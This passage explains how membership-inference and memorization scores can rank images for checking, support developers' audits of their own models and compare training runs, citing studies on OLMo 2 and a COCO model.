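An owner can still use inversion scores to decide which pictures to examine first. Zhang and colleagues regard this as sound because a later, more demanding check catches the mistakes. An agency might rank its pictures by how far each one's error falls below that of similar images, then try to make the model reproduce the top few hundred from captions. The agency should use a score designed to detect memorization rather than membership, since it is looking for memorized pictures. Widely copied pictures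 are a good place to start. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the language model OLMo 2, found that works appearing four to eight times in the training data became testable, while for most others the error rate was too high to support an individual accusation.

A developer auditing its own model is in a much stronger position than an outside accuser. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) separates such audits, carried out before release, from accusations that the other side may contest. The developer knows which images are members and can hold out a random sample before training to serve as matched non-members. For a small model, it can also retrain with and without particular images and measure the false positive rate that Zhang and colleagues define. A reassuring audit result applies only to the scores the developer tried, because a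 stronger score might detect members that those scores missed.

Scores are also useful for comparing training runs. If a developer scores the same images on two versions of a model with the same settings, much of the variation due to plain backgrounds or common subjects cancels out. Dubiński and colleagues applied CDI to one COCO model after every 100,000 training steps. The test could detect the use of published pictures from a set of 2,000 after the first 100,000 steps, and from a set of 300 after a million. A developer could use such comparisons to decide when to stop training, or to check whether removing duplicates reduced what the model retains about individual images.
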